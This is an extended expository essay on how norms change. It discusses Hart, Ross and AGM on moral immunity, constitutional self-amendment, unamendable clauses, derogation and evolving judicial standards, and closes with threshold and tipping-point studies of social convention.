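Gardner allows that there are pockets of moral authority but denies that there could be a general one, so even if the law can add to morality, parliament is not the moral legislature that Hart declared impossible. A legal norm becomes part of morality only if applying it to the people it covers is morally justified, and they need independent moral standards to judge whether it is. A body with power over all moral standards would also have power over those used to judge its own decisions, and nobody could then tell whether it had moral authority or merely claimed to.

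Legislators may also change people's moral duties unintentionally. Mark Greenberg holds, in *The Moral Impact Theory of Law* (2014), that a legal system is by its nature supposed to change the moral situation for the better. But a wicked enactment can create duties too. If a government orders people to hand over members of a persecuted minority, their neighbours may acquire a duty to hide them. Greenberg denies that such duties are legal ones, because a legal system is working defectively if it gives people reasons to undo what it has done. The government has changed what its subjects ought to do, but it has not enacted a moral norm, since their new duty is to thwart it.

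The appeal to a deeper principle therefore answers these examples, but it also narrows Hart's thesis. Almost any moral change can be described as a new application of an unchanged principle if the principle is as general as "Do not harm people without good reason." Most of the moral rules people live by are far more specific, so if only the most general principles are immune to deliberate change, much of everyday morality can be changed deliberately.

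### The death penalty in the Catholic catechism

The Catholic Church comes closer to being a moral legislature than any parliament does. It claims authority to teach on moral questions and publishes its teaching in the Catechism, an official text with numbered paragraphs. In August 2018 it announced that Pope Francis had approved a new paragraph on the death penalty. Until then, the Church had not ruled out execution where it was the only possible way to defend human lives against an aggressor, though it considered such cases very rare, if they existed at all. It now teaches that the death penalty is inadmissible because it attacks the inviolability and dignity of the person.

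In a letter to the bishops, the Vatican's doctrinal office described the revision as an authentic development of doctrine that did not contradict earlier teaching, although on paper it looks like a dated amendment. Its reasons included a growing awareness that people keep their dignity even after committing grave crimes, a changed understanding of the purpose of punishment, and more secure prisons, which can protect the public without executions. According to the letter, the principle of human dignity had not changed, but the Church now understood better what it required.

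This supports Hart on one point. Even an institution with recognised moral authority preferred to give reasons that would have counted against executions without its decision, rather than say that executions would be wrong from that August because it had decided so.

The claim that nothing fundamental changed is more doubtful. Better prisons can explain the revision without any change of principle, since the earlier text already allowed execution only when it was necessary. But if execution violates a dignity that a murderer never loses, it seems to have been wrong even when prisons were insecure, which would make the earlier teaching mistaken. Some Catholic scholars objected that the new paragraph contradicted scripture and centuries of teaching, and publicly asked the cardinals to urge the pope to withdraw it. Whether a revision develops a principle or replaces it depends on what the principle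 was, and people who want the revision have a reason to describe the principle in a way that fits it.

The announcement also could not guarantee that Catholics would agree. Those who defer to the Church on moral questions may have changed their view that week, and others who had long supported the death penalty could go on supporting it. The decision changed the text of the catechism, but the morality Catholics share could change only as individual Catholics were persuaded.

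### Why nobody can decree morality

Hart expected nearly all philosophers to accept that moral rules are immune from deliberate change, but to explain this immunity very differently. He meant the observation to be neutral between theories in metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. He described a range of views, from one extreme where moral principles are part of the fabric of the universe, to be discovered, to another where they express changing human attitudes, choices or feelings. Cane points out that Hart was unwilling to commit himself to any of these theories, but the choice between them does affect how firm the immunity is.

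If moral truths depend on nobody's decision, as realists hold, slavery was already wrong before people turned against it, and that change made their beliefs more accurate. A decree that slavery is permissible would be as futile as a decree that seven is not a prime number. Realism thus easily explains why moral norms cannot be enacted or repealed, but Hart's headmaster example shows why this immunity is poor evidence for realism. Traditions are entirely human products, yet nobody can enact one, so a standard may depend on people and still be impossible to change by decree.

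Constructivists regard morality as the outcome of a suitable kind of reasoning. On one version, the correct principles are those that people would agree to if nobody could exploit an advantage over anyone else. People voting in a parliament do have such advantages, so their vote cannot settle which principles are correct, though it may be weak evidence.

Conventionalists, such as Gilbert Harman, whom Cane mentions, hold that a society's morality consists of standards its members have come to share through countless adjustments to one another, as they do with a language. People can create such standards without intending to. Gardner observes that customary law also arises from the convergent actions of people who were not trying to create it. Conventionalism explains how people can make a morality without anyone decreeing it. But it also makes morality's immunity from deliberate change less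 secure than Hart thought. If shared practice creates moral standards, it could presumably include a practice of accepting whatever standards a certain person announces. The obedient villagers would then have a moral legislator, and their case would be unusual but coherent.

Expressivists think that when someone calls cruelty wrong, she expresses an attitude such as disapproval instead of describing a fact. Attitudes do not change on command. A woman who is appalled by cruelty to dogs may obey an order to stop complaining about it, but she cannot stop being appalled because parliament tells her to. This explains why decrees tend to fail, but not why cruelty would still be wrong if a decree did change people's attitudes. Most people would say that cruelty would remain wrong even if a drug removed everyone's disapproval of it overnight. Expressivists can agree, because when they judge that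 imagined case they express the disapproval they have now.

The theories also differ about what deliberate moral change would accomplish. If realism is true, a campaign that persuades a whole society changes what its members believe, and they may now be mistaken. A conventionalist may have to say that the campaign changed what is right in that society. Cane refers to an intermediate theory, Christopher McMahon's moral nominalism, which allows moral ideas to evolve and which McMahon offers as a better explanation of reasonable disagreement. None of these theories gives a legislature general power to settle what is right by voting, though conventionalism allows that a community might grant such a power.

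### Enacting, filling in and persuading

Engineering a moral norm may mean enacting it, so that an act becomes right or wrong simply because someone with authority declares it so. Hart's argument rules this out for critical morality, but not entirely for accepted morality. The example of the obedient villagers shows that a decree could change what a community praises and blames, but only because the villagers had already agreed to treat the leader's word as final.

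It may also mean filling in what an existing principle requires. Legislatures do this with rules of the road and taxes, and the Church says it did this with the death penalty. Gardner mentions that law can also help people do what they already have moral reason to do by supplying expertise, or by strengthening their resolve with new consequences for a familiar wrong. Filling in can add up to large changes, because each decision becomes part of what later decisions must fit. Cane cites the philosopher James Wallace, who argued that people resolve moral conflicts by interpreting and adapting their principles, and that this changes the principles and generates new ones. If Wallace is right, filling in a principle is not sharply separate from altering it, and a long series of honest interpretations could leave a community with a very different morality from the one it began with.

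Finally, engineering a moral norm may mean getting people to accept it. Lawyers and philosophers have mostly discussed a related question, whether law should enforce the morality people already have. Wall (2023) notes that hardly anyone objects when the law forbids murder, rape and burglary, so the interesting questions are which parts of morality it should enforce and how. Leslie Green (2013), in *Should Law Improve Morality?*, asks instead whether law should try to make a society's accepted morality better. He thinks it should, and considers both factual and moral obstacles.

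Hart's immunity argument leaves causal influence open, so it is not among the obstacles. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick even inverted the argument, inferring that because social morality consists of rules and these rules plainly change, there must be informal rules for changing them. Green replies that social rules need not have the crisp wording MacCormick expected, and that they can change without any rule of change. For example, the pronunciation of English has changed a great deal in five centuries without any rule for changing it.

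The factual obstacles are more serious. A law's existence depends mainly on officials, so it can exist even if most people don't share its standards or know much about it. Green cites research by Paul Robinson and John Darley that found a large gap between American criminal law and the public's moral views. He also cites Gerald Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope*, which questions whether courts can bring about much social change. With copyright, the law seems to have to keep intervening to sustain the rights it created, and many people who would never steal a book from a shop feel no guilt about downloading one illegally.

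How much a statute can influence moral opinion probably depends on the subject. Robinson and Robert Kurzban found that people agree far more about violence and theft than about drunk driving, alcohol and drugs. Few people would believe a legislature that declared theft harmless. The law has more room to influence opinion that is divided or unformed. Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, discuss how people may find law morally persuasive or treat it as a sign of what their group thinks, and how it can also provoke a backlash.

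A moral norm can also disappear without anyone adopting the opposite one. Green suggests that this has happened with homosexuality, which many people no longer regard as a moral issue. Abortion is different, because supporters of permissive and restrictive laws both think that control over pregnancy is morally important. Conduct is an unreliable guide to such changes. Teenage boys are notorious for bullying gay classmates, but Green thinks this is more likely because they feel their own identity is threatened than because they believe homosexuality is wrong. A legislature that wanted to know whether it had changed accepted morality would therefore have to find out why people behave as they do.

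The moral obstacles concern who should do the improving. The English judge Patrick Devlin held that a lawmaker's mandate is to preserve the essentials of his society, not to rebuild them according to his own ideas. This restraint is not entirely neutral, because keeping an old law may help sustain the morality behind it. But Devlin had a point, because lawmakers are fallible. Green cites a Human Rights Watch report, *This Alien Legacy* (2008), on how British colonial governments imposed laws against sodomy on many of the peoples they ruled. In several of these countries, politicians now defend the same laws as part of the national culture. If the laws did help shape local morality, they show that legislators can change what people accept for the worse. Green's earlier article, *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals* (2008), also stresses that law is morally fallible and brings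 risks of its own.

Still, he argues in the research-paper version of his 2013 article that it is often proper for law to try. His example is consent to sex, which he discusses only between men and women. He wants the law to change what people regard as valid consent. In his view, a person consents by agreeing, which is something she does, though not necessarily in words. English law already comes close to this. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if he or she agrees by choice and has the freedom and capacity to choose.

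Parliament enacted a definition of consent, and courts had to apply it from the day it came into force. The moral principle that sex requires consent did not change, but the definition helps to fill in what that principle demands. It is uncertain whether people will come to accept the definition in their own lives. Green cites an experiment by Dan Kahan on whether people think that "no" can sometimes mean "yes". The strongest influence on their answers was what Kahan called their cultural style, which Green describes as roughly how conservative and sexist they are. Older women with sexist views were the most likely to think that it can. As a juror, such a woman can be required to apply the statute, but her beliefs may not change.

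## How legal systems change their own rules

If Parliament replaced the definition of consent in the Sexual Offences Act next year, the new definition would be law because both Houses had passed it and the monarch had assented. In the United States, a federal statute must also fall within the powers the Constitution gives Congress, or the courts may refuse to apply it.

Amending a constitution is usually harder than passing an ordinary law. Under section 88 of Denmark's constitution, reprinted in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for mandatory referendums at national level*, parliament must pass the amendment and then face an election. If the new parliament passes the same text, a referendum follows within six months. A majority of those voting, equal to at least 40 per cent of the electorate, must approve the amendment. *The Constitution* (2020), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of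 Danish Politics*, counts only four amendments after the constitution's first fifteen years, the latest in 1953.

Judges can change the law without changing its text. The wording of the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause was the same in 1896, when the Supreme Court upheld "separate but equal", as in 1954, when it ruled against segregated public schools. A court needs a case within its jurisdiction, and it has to present its decision as an interpretation of the existing text because it has no power to write a new one. The decision also has little effect unless other officials follow it, which many in the South refused to do for years after 1954. Whether the Court changed the law in 1954 or corrected its own mistake depends on whether its 1896 interpretation was ever right.

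### Can an amendment clause replace itself?

Hart's rules of change authorise people to alter other rules, but sometimes people want to alter a rule of change itself. The encyclopaedia article *1939 Danish constitutional referendum* records that nearly 92 per cent of voters supported an amendment that year. It failed because they made up only 44.5 per cent of the electorate, and the constitution then required 45 per cent. In 1953 the Danes used their amendment procedure to change the procedure itself, adopting a new constitution that lowered the requirement to 40 per cent. Support for the new constitution exceeded the old requirement by less than a percentage point.

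The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this logically impossible on the usual understanding of it. Afonso da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, sets out the argument Ross published in 1969. Every legal authority gets its power from a rule that a higher authority issued. A minister may get hers from a statute, and parliament gets its power from the constitution. The people and bodies who can amend the constitution get theirs from section 88, but no higher authority issued section 88. Ross therefore took it to be the basic norm of Danish law, and asked how anyone could lawfully replace it. Suppose they use section 88 itself:

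1. The constitution may be amended by procedure P, and only by P.
2. The Danes have used P to adopt a rule that the constitution may be amended by procedure Q, and only by Q.
3. Therefore, the constitution may be amended by Q, and only by Q.

The conclusion contradicts the rule in the first line. A valid deduction from consistent premises cannot contradict either premise, so this deduction is invalid. Ross assumed that new law gets its validity from old law by deduction, so he concluded that section 88 could not authorise its own replacement. He compared such a replacement to a father with complete authority ordering his son to stop obeying him. If the son acts independently only because his father told him to, he is still obeying, and another order could end his independence.

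Ross also objected that a clause authorising its own amendment would refer to itself, and he thought self-referring sentences meaningless. To work out what "this statement" refers to in "This statement is false", for example, a reader must return to the same sentence and interpret the same words again, without end. Hart replied that "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" makes sense because it refers to other provisions as well as itself. Ross then limited his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves, so it no longer applied to amendment clauses.

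Ross considered whether a new clause might become law only because people accept it. He rejected this as contrary to the facts because Danish citizens, politicians and courts would regard any attempt to change section 88 by another procedure as illegal. He proposed instead that an unwritten rule stands above section 88. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. Parents can similarly tell their children to obey a babysitter, and then whoever the babysitter appoints. On this view, section 88 never authorises its own replacement. The unwritten rule does, and nobody can change that rule. Ross's proposal resembles the theory of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* based each legal system on a norm that no one enacts and that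 people presuppose when they treat the constitution as binding.

The philosopher Norbert Hoerster asked what Ross's rule would mean to islanders whose ancestors adopted it a hundred generations ago and who have replaced their amendment clause 99 times since. They might not know what the original rule said. Even if they did, what would matter to them is whether they accept the current clause. Afonso da Silva adds that Ross gave no reason to think the unwritten rule has the content he gave it. It could just as well require people to obey the authority until that authority names a successor, and then give every citizen a right to resist.

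Hart had a simpler answer, which the American philosopher Peter Suber quotes in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*. The old clause governs amendments until the new one replaces it, and the new one governs them afterwards, so the two never conflict. Ross replied that this removes only the legal contradiction, which exists when inconsistent laws are in force together. The two clauses still contradict each other in content, which is why one has to replace the other. The Argentine legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin strengthened Hart's answer by treating the constitution before and after the amendment as two different sets of rules. The word "constitution" then refers to different things in Ross's premise and his conclusion. But as Ratti (2019) points out in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, this assumes that the new clause has displaced the old one. Adopting a clause does not by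 itself remove an earlier one, which requires either express repeal or a rule that later law prevails over earlier law.

Legal systems usually have such a rule, so Hart's answer seems to resolve the contradiction. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) traces the difficulty to the elementary logic Ross used, which cannot represent time. Suber thinks a logic of time could probably remove the contradiction, but he sees a further problem with modelling legal change as deduction. The new clause would depend on the authority of a clause no longer in force, whereas a conclusion fails if its premise is withdrawn. Yet laws do sometimes outlast the power that made them. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* gives the example of British statutes that Canadian courts still apply, although Canada no longer recognises Britain's power to make its laws. This suggests that deduction is a poor model of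 legislation, as Hart hinted.

In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, Suber (1990) agrees with Ross that self-amendment is contradictory but argues that it can still be lawful. Law is whatever the people and officials of a society accept as law, and they can accept something illogical. As evidence, Suber reports in another chapter, *Self-Application*, that forty-seven of the fifty American states have used the amendment clauses of their constitutions to change those same clauses. No court has struck down any of the changes, and apart from Ross, Suber found no one who had called them paradoxical.

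Suber compares Ross to the natural law theorists. If people can make an immoral law, as positivists believe, they can presumably make an illogical one. He also argues that Ross's model would make all law impossible. If every valid rule needs an earlier and higher rule to authorise it, a legal system needs an infinite series of earlier rules, and no revolutionary government could become lawful.

The count shows that American lawyers treat self-amendment as valid, but not that it involves a contradiction they have had to tolerate. Ross's observation about the Danes also still needs explaining, since they would accept a new clause only if it had been adopted through the old procedure. Suber can say that the Danes accept the procedure too. Afonso da Silva instead calls every such change a break in legal continuity, after which the country has a different constitution. It is hard to see what this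 break amounts to in practice if the same judges go on applying nearly all the same law.

The puzzle matters more in practice when lawmakers try to limit their successors. Members of the British Labour Party have occasionally proposed abolishing the House of Lords, and some lawyers have doubted whether Parliament could do so permanently. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited legislative power. Under continuing power, each parliament can make any law except one that binds later parliaments. Under self-embracing power, a parliament can also bind its successors, leaving them with less power than it had. Suber doubts that such limits would last, because later citizens and officials may decide that no generation can bind the next, and then repeal them.

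### Rules that no amendment may touch

Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment affecting the division of the country into federal states, their participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government legislate on its own. The Reichstag passed that act under the amendment procedure, by a two-thirds majority, while Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding.

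Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, so a parliament might delete it with one amendment and abolish the federal states with another. The jurist Ferreira Filho defended this two-step method for Brazil, whose constitution protects a similar core, arguing that anyone who wanted the amendment clause to be unchangeable could have said so. Afonso da Silva replies that the power to amend comes from the people or assembly who made the constitution, so those who hold it cannot widen it, just as a president cannot enlarge her own powers merely because no article forbids it. His argument implies that even an unprotected amendment procedure cannot be changed, which is hard to reconcile with the 47 American states. A better reason to reject the two-step method for clauses like Article 79(3) is that anyone could foresee it would make the protection worthless.

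Critics object that such clauses let the dead rule the living. The French declaration of rights of 1793, which drew on the ideas of Condorcet, stated that "a generation cannot subject future generations to its own laws". Defenders can reply that abolishing elections would bind later generations far more tightly than a rule against abolishing them. This argument justifies putting free elections beyond amendment, and probably free speech, since later citizens need both to change anything else. It gives much weaker support for protecting the division into federal states, because people can govern themselves well in a unitary country. Article 146 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, partly addresses the objection by providing that the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force. If the people can use this route to replace even the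 protected clauses, Article 79(3) limits only parliament.

The clause also leaves judges to decide what it protects. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment that allowed officials to secretly tap telephones and, in some cases, replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. Five judges found the amendment compatible with Article 79(3) and three disagreed. German legal scholars rejected the decision almost unanimously, according to Afonso da Silva.

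India's constitution contains no unamendable clause, but its Supreme Court has ruled that some of its features cannot be amended away. In 1970 Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged the state's land reforms, which threatened the monastery's property. Parliament then amended the constitution to protect such reforms and to confirm that it could amend any part of the text. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), seven of thirteen judges held that Article 368, the amendment clause, does not allow Parliament to alter the constitution's basic structure. They reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it without destroying it. Several of them named democracy, secularism and the separation of powers among its basic features, but they did not agree on a full list.

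Critics can press the charge about later generations harder here, because India's limit came from a one-vote majority of judges rather than a written clause like Germany's Article 79(3), and voters cannot amend it away. Parliament tried to remove the limit in 1976, during Indira Gandhi's emergency rule, by declaring that its power to amend was unlimited and that no court could question an amendment. In 1980 the Supreme Court of India struck this down too, because it would have destroyed the constitution's basic structure. In 2007 nine judges led by Chief Justice Sabharwal extended the test to laws that Parliament had placed on a protected list, the Ninth Schedule, since the day of the 1973 judgment.

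The best argument for India's basic structure doctrine is how Parliament used its power to amend the constitution. After a court annulled Indira Gandhi's election, her majority passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing a prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment in November 1975, although it upheld her election on other grounds. If the power to amend had been unlimited, a sitting majority could have protected its leader from electoral law. This is a reason for judges to protect elections, but not every feature they think is basic.

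### What repeal removes

Repealing a rule looks simpler than changing a constitution, but it is harder when the rule is an unwritten consequence of other rules. Suppose a town council has adopted Hart's example of a rule that no vehicles may enter the park. An ambulance is a vehicle, so no ambulance may enter. After a man collapses by the pond, the council wants to remove this consequence. It cannot cross the consequence out, because nobody wrote it down. It has to change either the rule or the classification of ambulances as vehicles.

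The council could repeal the rule, but that would allow lorries in too. It could declare that ambulances are not vehicles, but that might accidentally exempt them from a rule that vehicles must have insurance. Most councils would narrow the rule to vehicles other than ambulances, though fire engines would then raise the same problem. Each of these changes removes the unwanted result, and there is no logical reason to prefer one over another. If the park also has a rule against engines, the council has to deal with that as well.

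The council might instead keep the old rule and add a new one that lets ambulances enter. The two rules then conflict, and people need a further rule to determine which prevails. Kelsen denied for most of his life that conflicting norms could both be valid law, then came to believe it in the 1960s (Duxbury, 2007). Duxbury finds this later view wholly unconvincing. But Kelsen was at least right that a conflict does not by itself erase either rule.

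In England before 1850, if Parliament repealed an Act that had itself repealed an earlier one, the earliest Act came back into force. Now the earliest Act normally stays repealed unless Parliament revives it. Either rule would have been consistent, and lawmakers chose between them.

Guarinoni (2006), in *Derogación y después*, credits Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón with first noticing the logical problems of derogation, the lawyers' term for removing all or part of a norm. Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson then worked on these problems in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), where they looked for the largest parts of a code from which the unwanted result does not follow. In the park example there are two, the rule without the classification and the classification without the rule. Keeping only what they have in common would remove both the rule and the classification,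 which is more than the council wanted. To choose between the two parts, Alchourrón and Makinson used a ranking of the regulations, much as lawyers put a statute above a by-law. If a national statute classifies ambulances as vehicles, the council must give up its own rule. But the ranking comes from the legal system, and it may leave several candidates tied.

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors had meanwhile been studying how people change their beliefs, which raises the same problem. A traveller believes that every train to Leeds stops at York and that she is on a train to Leeds. When it passes through York without stopping, she has to give up one of these beliefs, and the sight of the platform going by does not tell her which. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published the general theory now known by their initials, AGM. It treats a person's beliefs as a set *K* that contains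 everything which follows from them. To accept a new belief *p* that conflicts with the set, she first removes enough to stop it implying that *p* is false, and then adds *p*:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here ∗ stands for revision, ÷ for removal, + for addition and ¬ for "not". In AGM, removing a belief means taking the largest subsets of *K* that do not imply it, selecting the best of them and keeping the statements those have in common. Since *K* includes all its consequences, it already contains the statement that vehicles other than ambulances may not enter, which follows from the original rule. That statement can remain when the original rule is removed, so AGM allows for the council's narrower rule. AGM sets conditions that any reasonable selection must meet, but the user has to decide which subsets are best.

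People who revise a moral code are in the same position. Catholics who gave up the conclusion that execution is sometimes permissible still had to decide which of their earlier beliefs had been wrong, and the Vatican and its critics disagreed about that.

### New values in old texts

When judges reinterpret a text, they change its legal effect without changing its wording. The hardest cases involve words that express a moral judgment, such as "cruel" in the US Constitution's Eighth Amendment (1791), which bans "cruel and unusual punishments."

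In 1944 Albert Trop, an American private, escaped from an army stockade in Casablanca. He was gone for less than a day and was already returning when an army truck picked him up. A court martial convicted him of desertion, and when he applied for a passport eight years later, he learned that he had lost his citizenship. In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, said that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, must draw its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". He relied mostly on foreign evidence. A United Nations survey of 84 countries had found that only the Philippines and Turkey took away citizenship for desertion.

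The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Tyrer v. United Kingdom* (1978). A juvenile court on the Isle of Man had sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged fifteen, to three strokes of the birch for assaulting another pupil. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights forbids degrading punishment. The court called the Convention "a living instrument", which judges must interpret in the light of present-day conditions, and said it could not help being influenced by the accepted penal standards of the member states. Very few of them still allowed courts to order beatings. But about 31,000 of the island's roughly 45,000 voters had signed a petition to keep the birch. The judges answered that people may support a punishment because they think it deters crime, and that an effective punishment can still be degrading. Judge Fitzmaurice disagreed with the majority that the birching degraded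 a boy, but admitted that his own schooling, in which beatings were normal, might have coloured his view.

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), a Missouri case about a murder committed at seventeen, the Supreme Court voted five to four to forbid states from executing people for crimes they committed at sixteen or seventeen, which it had allowed in 1989. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, counted thirty states that ruled out such executions, twelve that had no death penalty and eighteen that exempted offenders under eighteen. Five states had ruled them out since 1989, no state had moved the other way, and only three states had carried one out in the previous ten years. The majority also relied on its own judgment that adolescents are less mature and more open to pressure, and mentioned as confirmation that no other country still officially approved of the practice.

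In all these cases the result depended partly on whose standards the judges counted. If they had counted only the islanders' standards, Tyrer would probably have lost. In *Roper*, Justice Antonin Scalia objected that states without a death penalty had expressed no view on whether to exempt young offenders from it. Of the thirty-eight states with a death penalty, eighteen had such an exemption, which is fewer than half. Kennedy could answer that a state that executes nobody has also rejected executing seventeen-year-olds. Both ways of counting are defensible, so the judges had to decide what the count should measure before they could use it to settle the case.

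Scalia's more basic objection came from his originalism, the belief that judges should give a constitutional text the meaning it had when people adopted it. In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) he argued that people put rights into a constitution because they fear that later generations may have worse values, so judges who update those rights defeat their purpose. Citizens who want new rights can pass a statute or an amendment. When judges create those rights instead, in his view, a few unelected lawyers decide the country's morality and, by calling it interpretation, avoid the procedures that bind everyone else.

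Justice John Paul Stevens replied in *Roper* that if the amendment's meaning had been frozen when it was drafted, states could still execute seven-year-olds. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, commenting on Scalia's essay, distinguished what the drafters said from what they expected to follow from it. They could have listed the punishments they had in mind, but instead they forbade cruel ones. A judge who asks what is really cruel is therefore applying their rule, even if the result would have surprised them. This answers the charge that she has abandoned the text, but it does not explain why her view of cruelty should prevail over a legislature's. Courts count what legislatures have done partly to avoid that question.

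The count also becomes less reliable once a court has ruled. After *Roper*, a state whose citizens came to favour executing seventeen-year-olds could not legalise it, so the evidence tends to move only towards prohibition. Legislatures can still protest. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment forbids the death penalty for raping a child if the child did not die and the offender did not intend her death. Florida authorised it anyway in 2023 and stated in the statute that the Court had been wrong.

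## How social norms change and what deliberate attempts achieve

Social norms have no formal procedure for amendment, as a constitution can. They rest on what people expect of one another, so changing a norm requires changing what people do or what they believe about others. This can be easy when those beliefs are false. People who have followed a custom they dislike for years may abandon it within months once a few of them have openly stopped.

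When people drop a norm, they may have changed their minds about right and wrong, or they may only have learned that their neighbours never cared about it. Researchers can record what people do, ask what they think others approve of, or ask what they themselves think is right. Few studies measure all three, and the results don't always change together.

### A hundred people in a square

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained how behaviour can change suddenly among people whose preferences stay the same. His main example is a riot, where each person's risk of arrest falls as more people join. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before she thinks joining is worthwhile. Some people would start a riot themselves, and others would join only after almost everyone else had.

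Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only the first person riots, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, even though the crowds differ by only one person and their average thresholds by 0.01.

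The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share rioting at time *t*. In the next period, everyone whose threshold has been reached is rioting:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the equation gives a riot of about four people, but with 13, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both crowds, but the second has slightly more people with very low thresholds, just enough to set off those who were nearly ready to join.

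The same reasoning applies to norms if a person's threshold is how many others must break the norm before they will. In another of Granovetter's examples, people sit through a boring lecture because too few others have left. A cascade should stop early where many people hold the norm as a moral one in Bicchieri's sense, because they will keep to it even if everyone else breaks it.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) stress that a group's wishes can be a poor guide to what it does. A crowd in which everyone is eager to act may do nothing because nobody will go first, while everyone in Granovetter's crowd riots despite its much higher average threshold. Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little randomness in behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups, so the outcome need not depend on one person as it does in Granovetter's example. In the second square, for instance,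 someone with a threshold of 2 might join early on a whim, and the riot would resume.

### How many people it takes

Granovetter took thresholds as given, and nobody can observe them in a real crowd. Experimenters can at least control how many people push for change. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten separate groups. In every round, group members were paired at random, and both partners typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partners', but each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who kept typing a different name.

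In groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers' model explains why a quarter is enough, even though a player does best by going along with the majority. It assumes that players choose the name that would have paid best against their recent partners, and the participants behaved roughly as if they remembered the last twelve. If 15 per cent of the people a player meets use the new name, the chance that more than half of twelve partners use it is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 70. A few players therefore switch after an unusual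 run of partners, and each switch makes the next a little more likely. In a group with enough confederates, people switch faster than they revert.

Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 per cent to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates of the necessary minority ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and in their own model the figure depends on how much people remember. The name they overturned was also a convention in Bicchieri's sense, since no player had a reason to prefer one name, let alone to think the other wrong. In simulations where people leaned towards the old name, a slightly larger minority still succeeded, but people can hold a moral conviction much more firmly than that. The researchers recorded only which names people typed. They also noted that governments can use confederates, citing research on people whom the Chinese government encouraged to join online discussions anonymously and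 steer the conversation towards national pride.

### Groups that keep a norm nobody wants

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied when people abandon a norm that has become harmful in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They put 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, nearly all with twenty members. In each period, students were randomly paired and chose blue or green. At first blue paid everyone better, so every group settled on it. Partners who chose different colours both lost money, and a student lost more if her colour was less common in the group. Then green began to pay more than blue for one randomly selected student after another, until it was better for all of them. The researchers told everyone how fast this would happen, so false beliefs about what others preferred could not explain why a group stayed with blue.

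The researchers worked out when a student should switch. Let *b* be what she gains from her preferred colour and *p* the largest penalty for a mismatch. If she thinks her own choice has no effect on the others, she should switch once the share who have already done so reaches

0.5 − 0.5 × *b*/*p*

They call this the tipping threshold. In the basic version, *b* was only 14 per cent of *p*, so the threshold was 43 per cent. A student who believes that her switch will bring the change forward by γ rounds has a lower threshold, 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)*b*/*p*. To be willing to go first in the basic version, she would have to believe that she could bring the change forward by more than six rounds. With a tipping threshold of 30 per cent, one and a half rounds would be enough.

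None of the six groups with the 43 per cent threshold changed, although by the end almost everyone would have been better off with green. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 30 or 23 per cent, by raising the gain from green or cutting the penalty, eleven of twelve groups changed.

In another version the students set the penalties themselves. They could have made switching cheap, but five of the six groups stayed with blue. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, the researchers' VoxEU summary, explains that students who still preferred blue began by choosing high penalties. Students who would have gained from green then raised theirs too, to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Those who had just lost a lot of money to a mismatch were especially likely to do so.

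The researchers also tried to change what students expected while leaving the threshold at 43 per cent. Five of six groups changed after a poll let students say which colour they preferred. Four of six changed when the instructions described what people in other groups had come to prefer. Only one of six changed when students got faster news of what others were choosing, probably because the news showed them how many still chose blue. Only half the groups changed when the first to switch were offered a reward, which encouraged students who were nearly ready to switch anyway but did nothing for those who had to follow. Half the smaller groups, of ten students, also changed, but so slowly that students in this version earned less on average than in any other. The losses during a change can exceed the gains, even when everyone benefits in the end.

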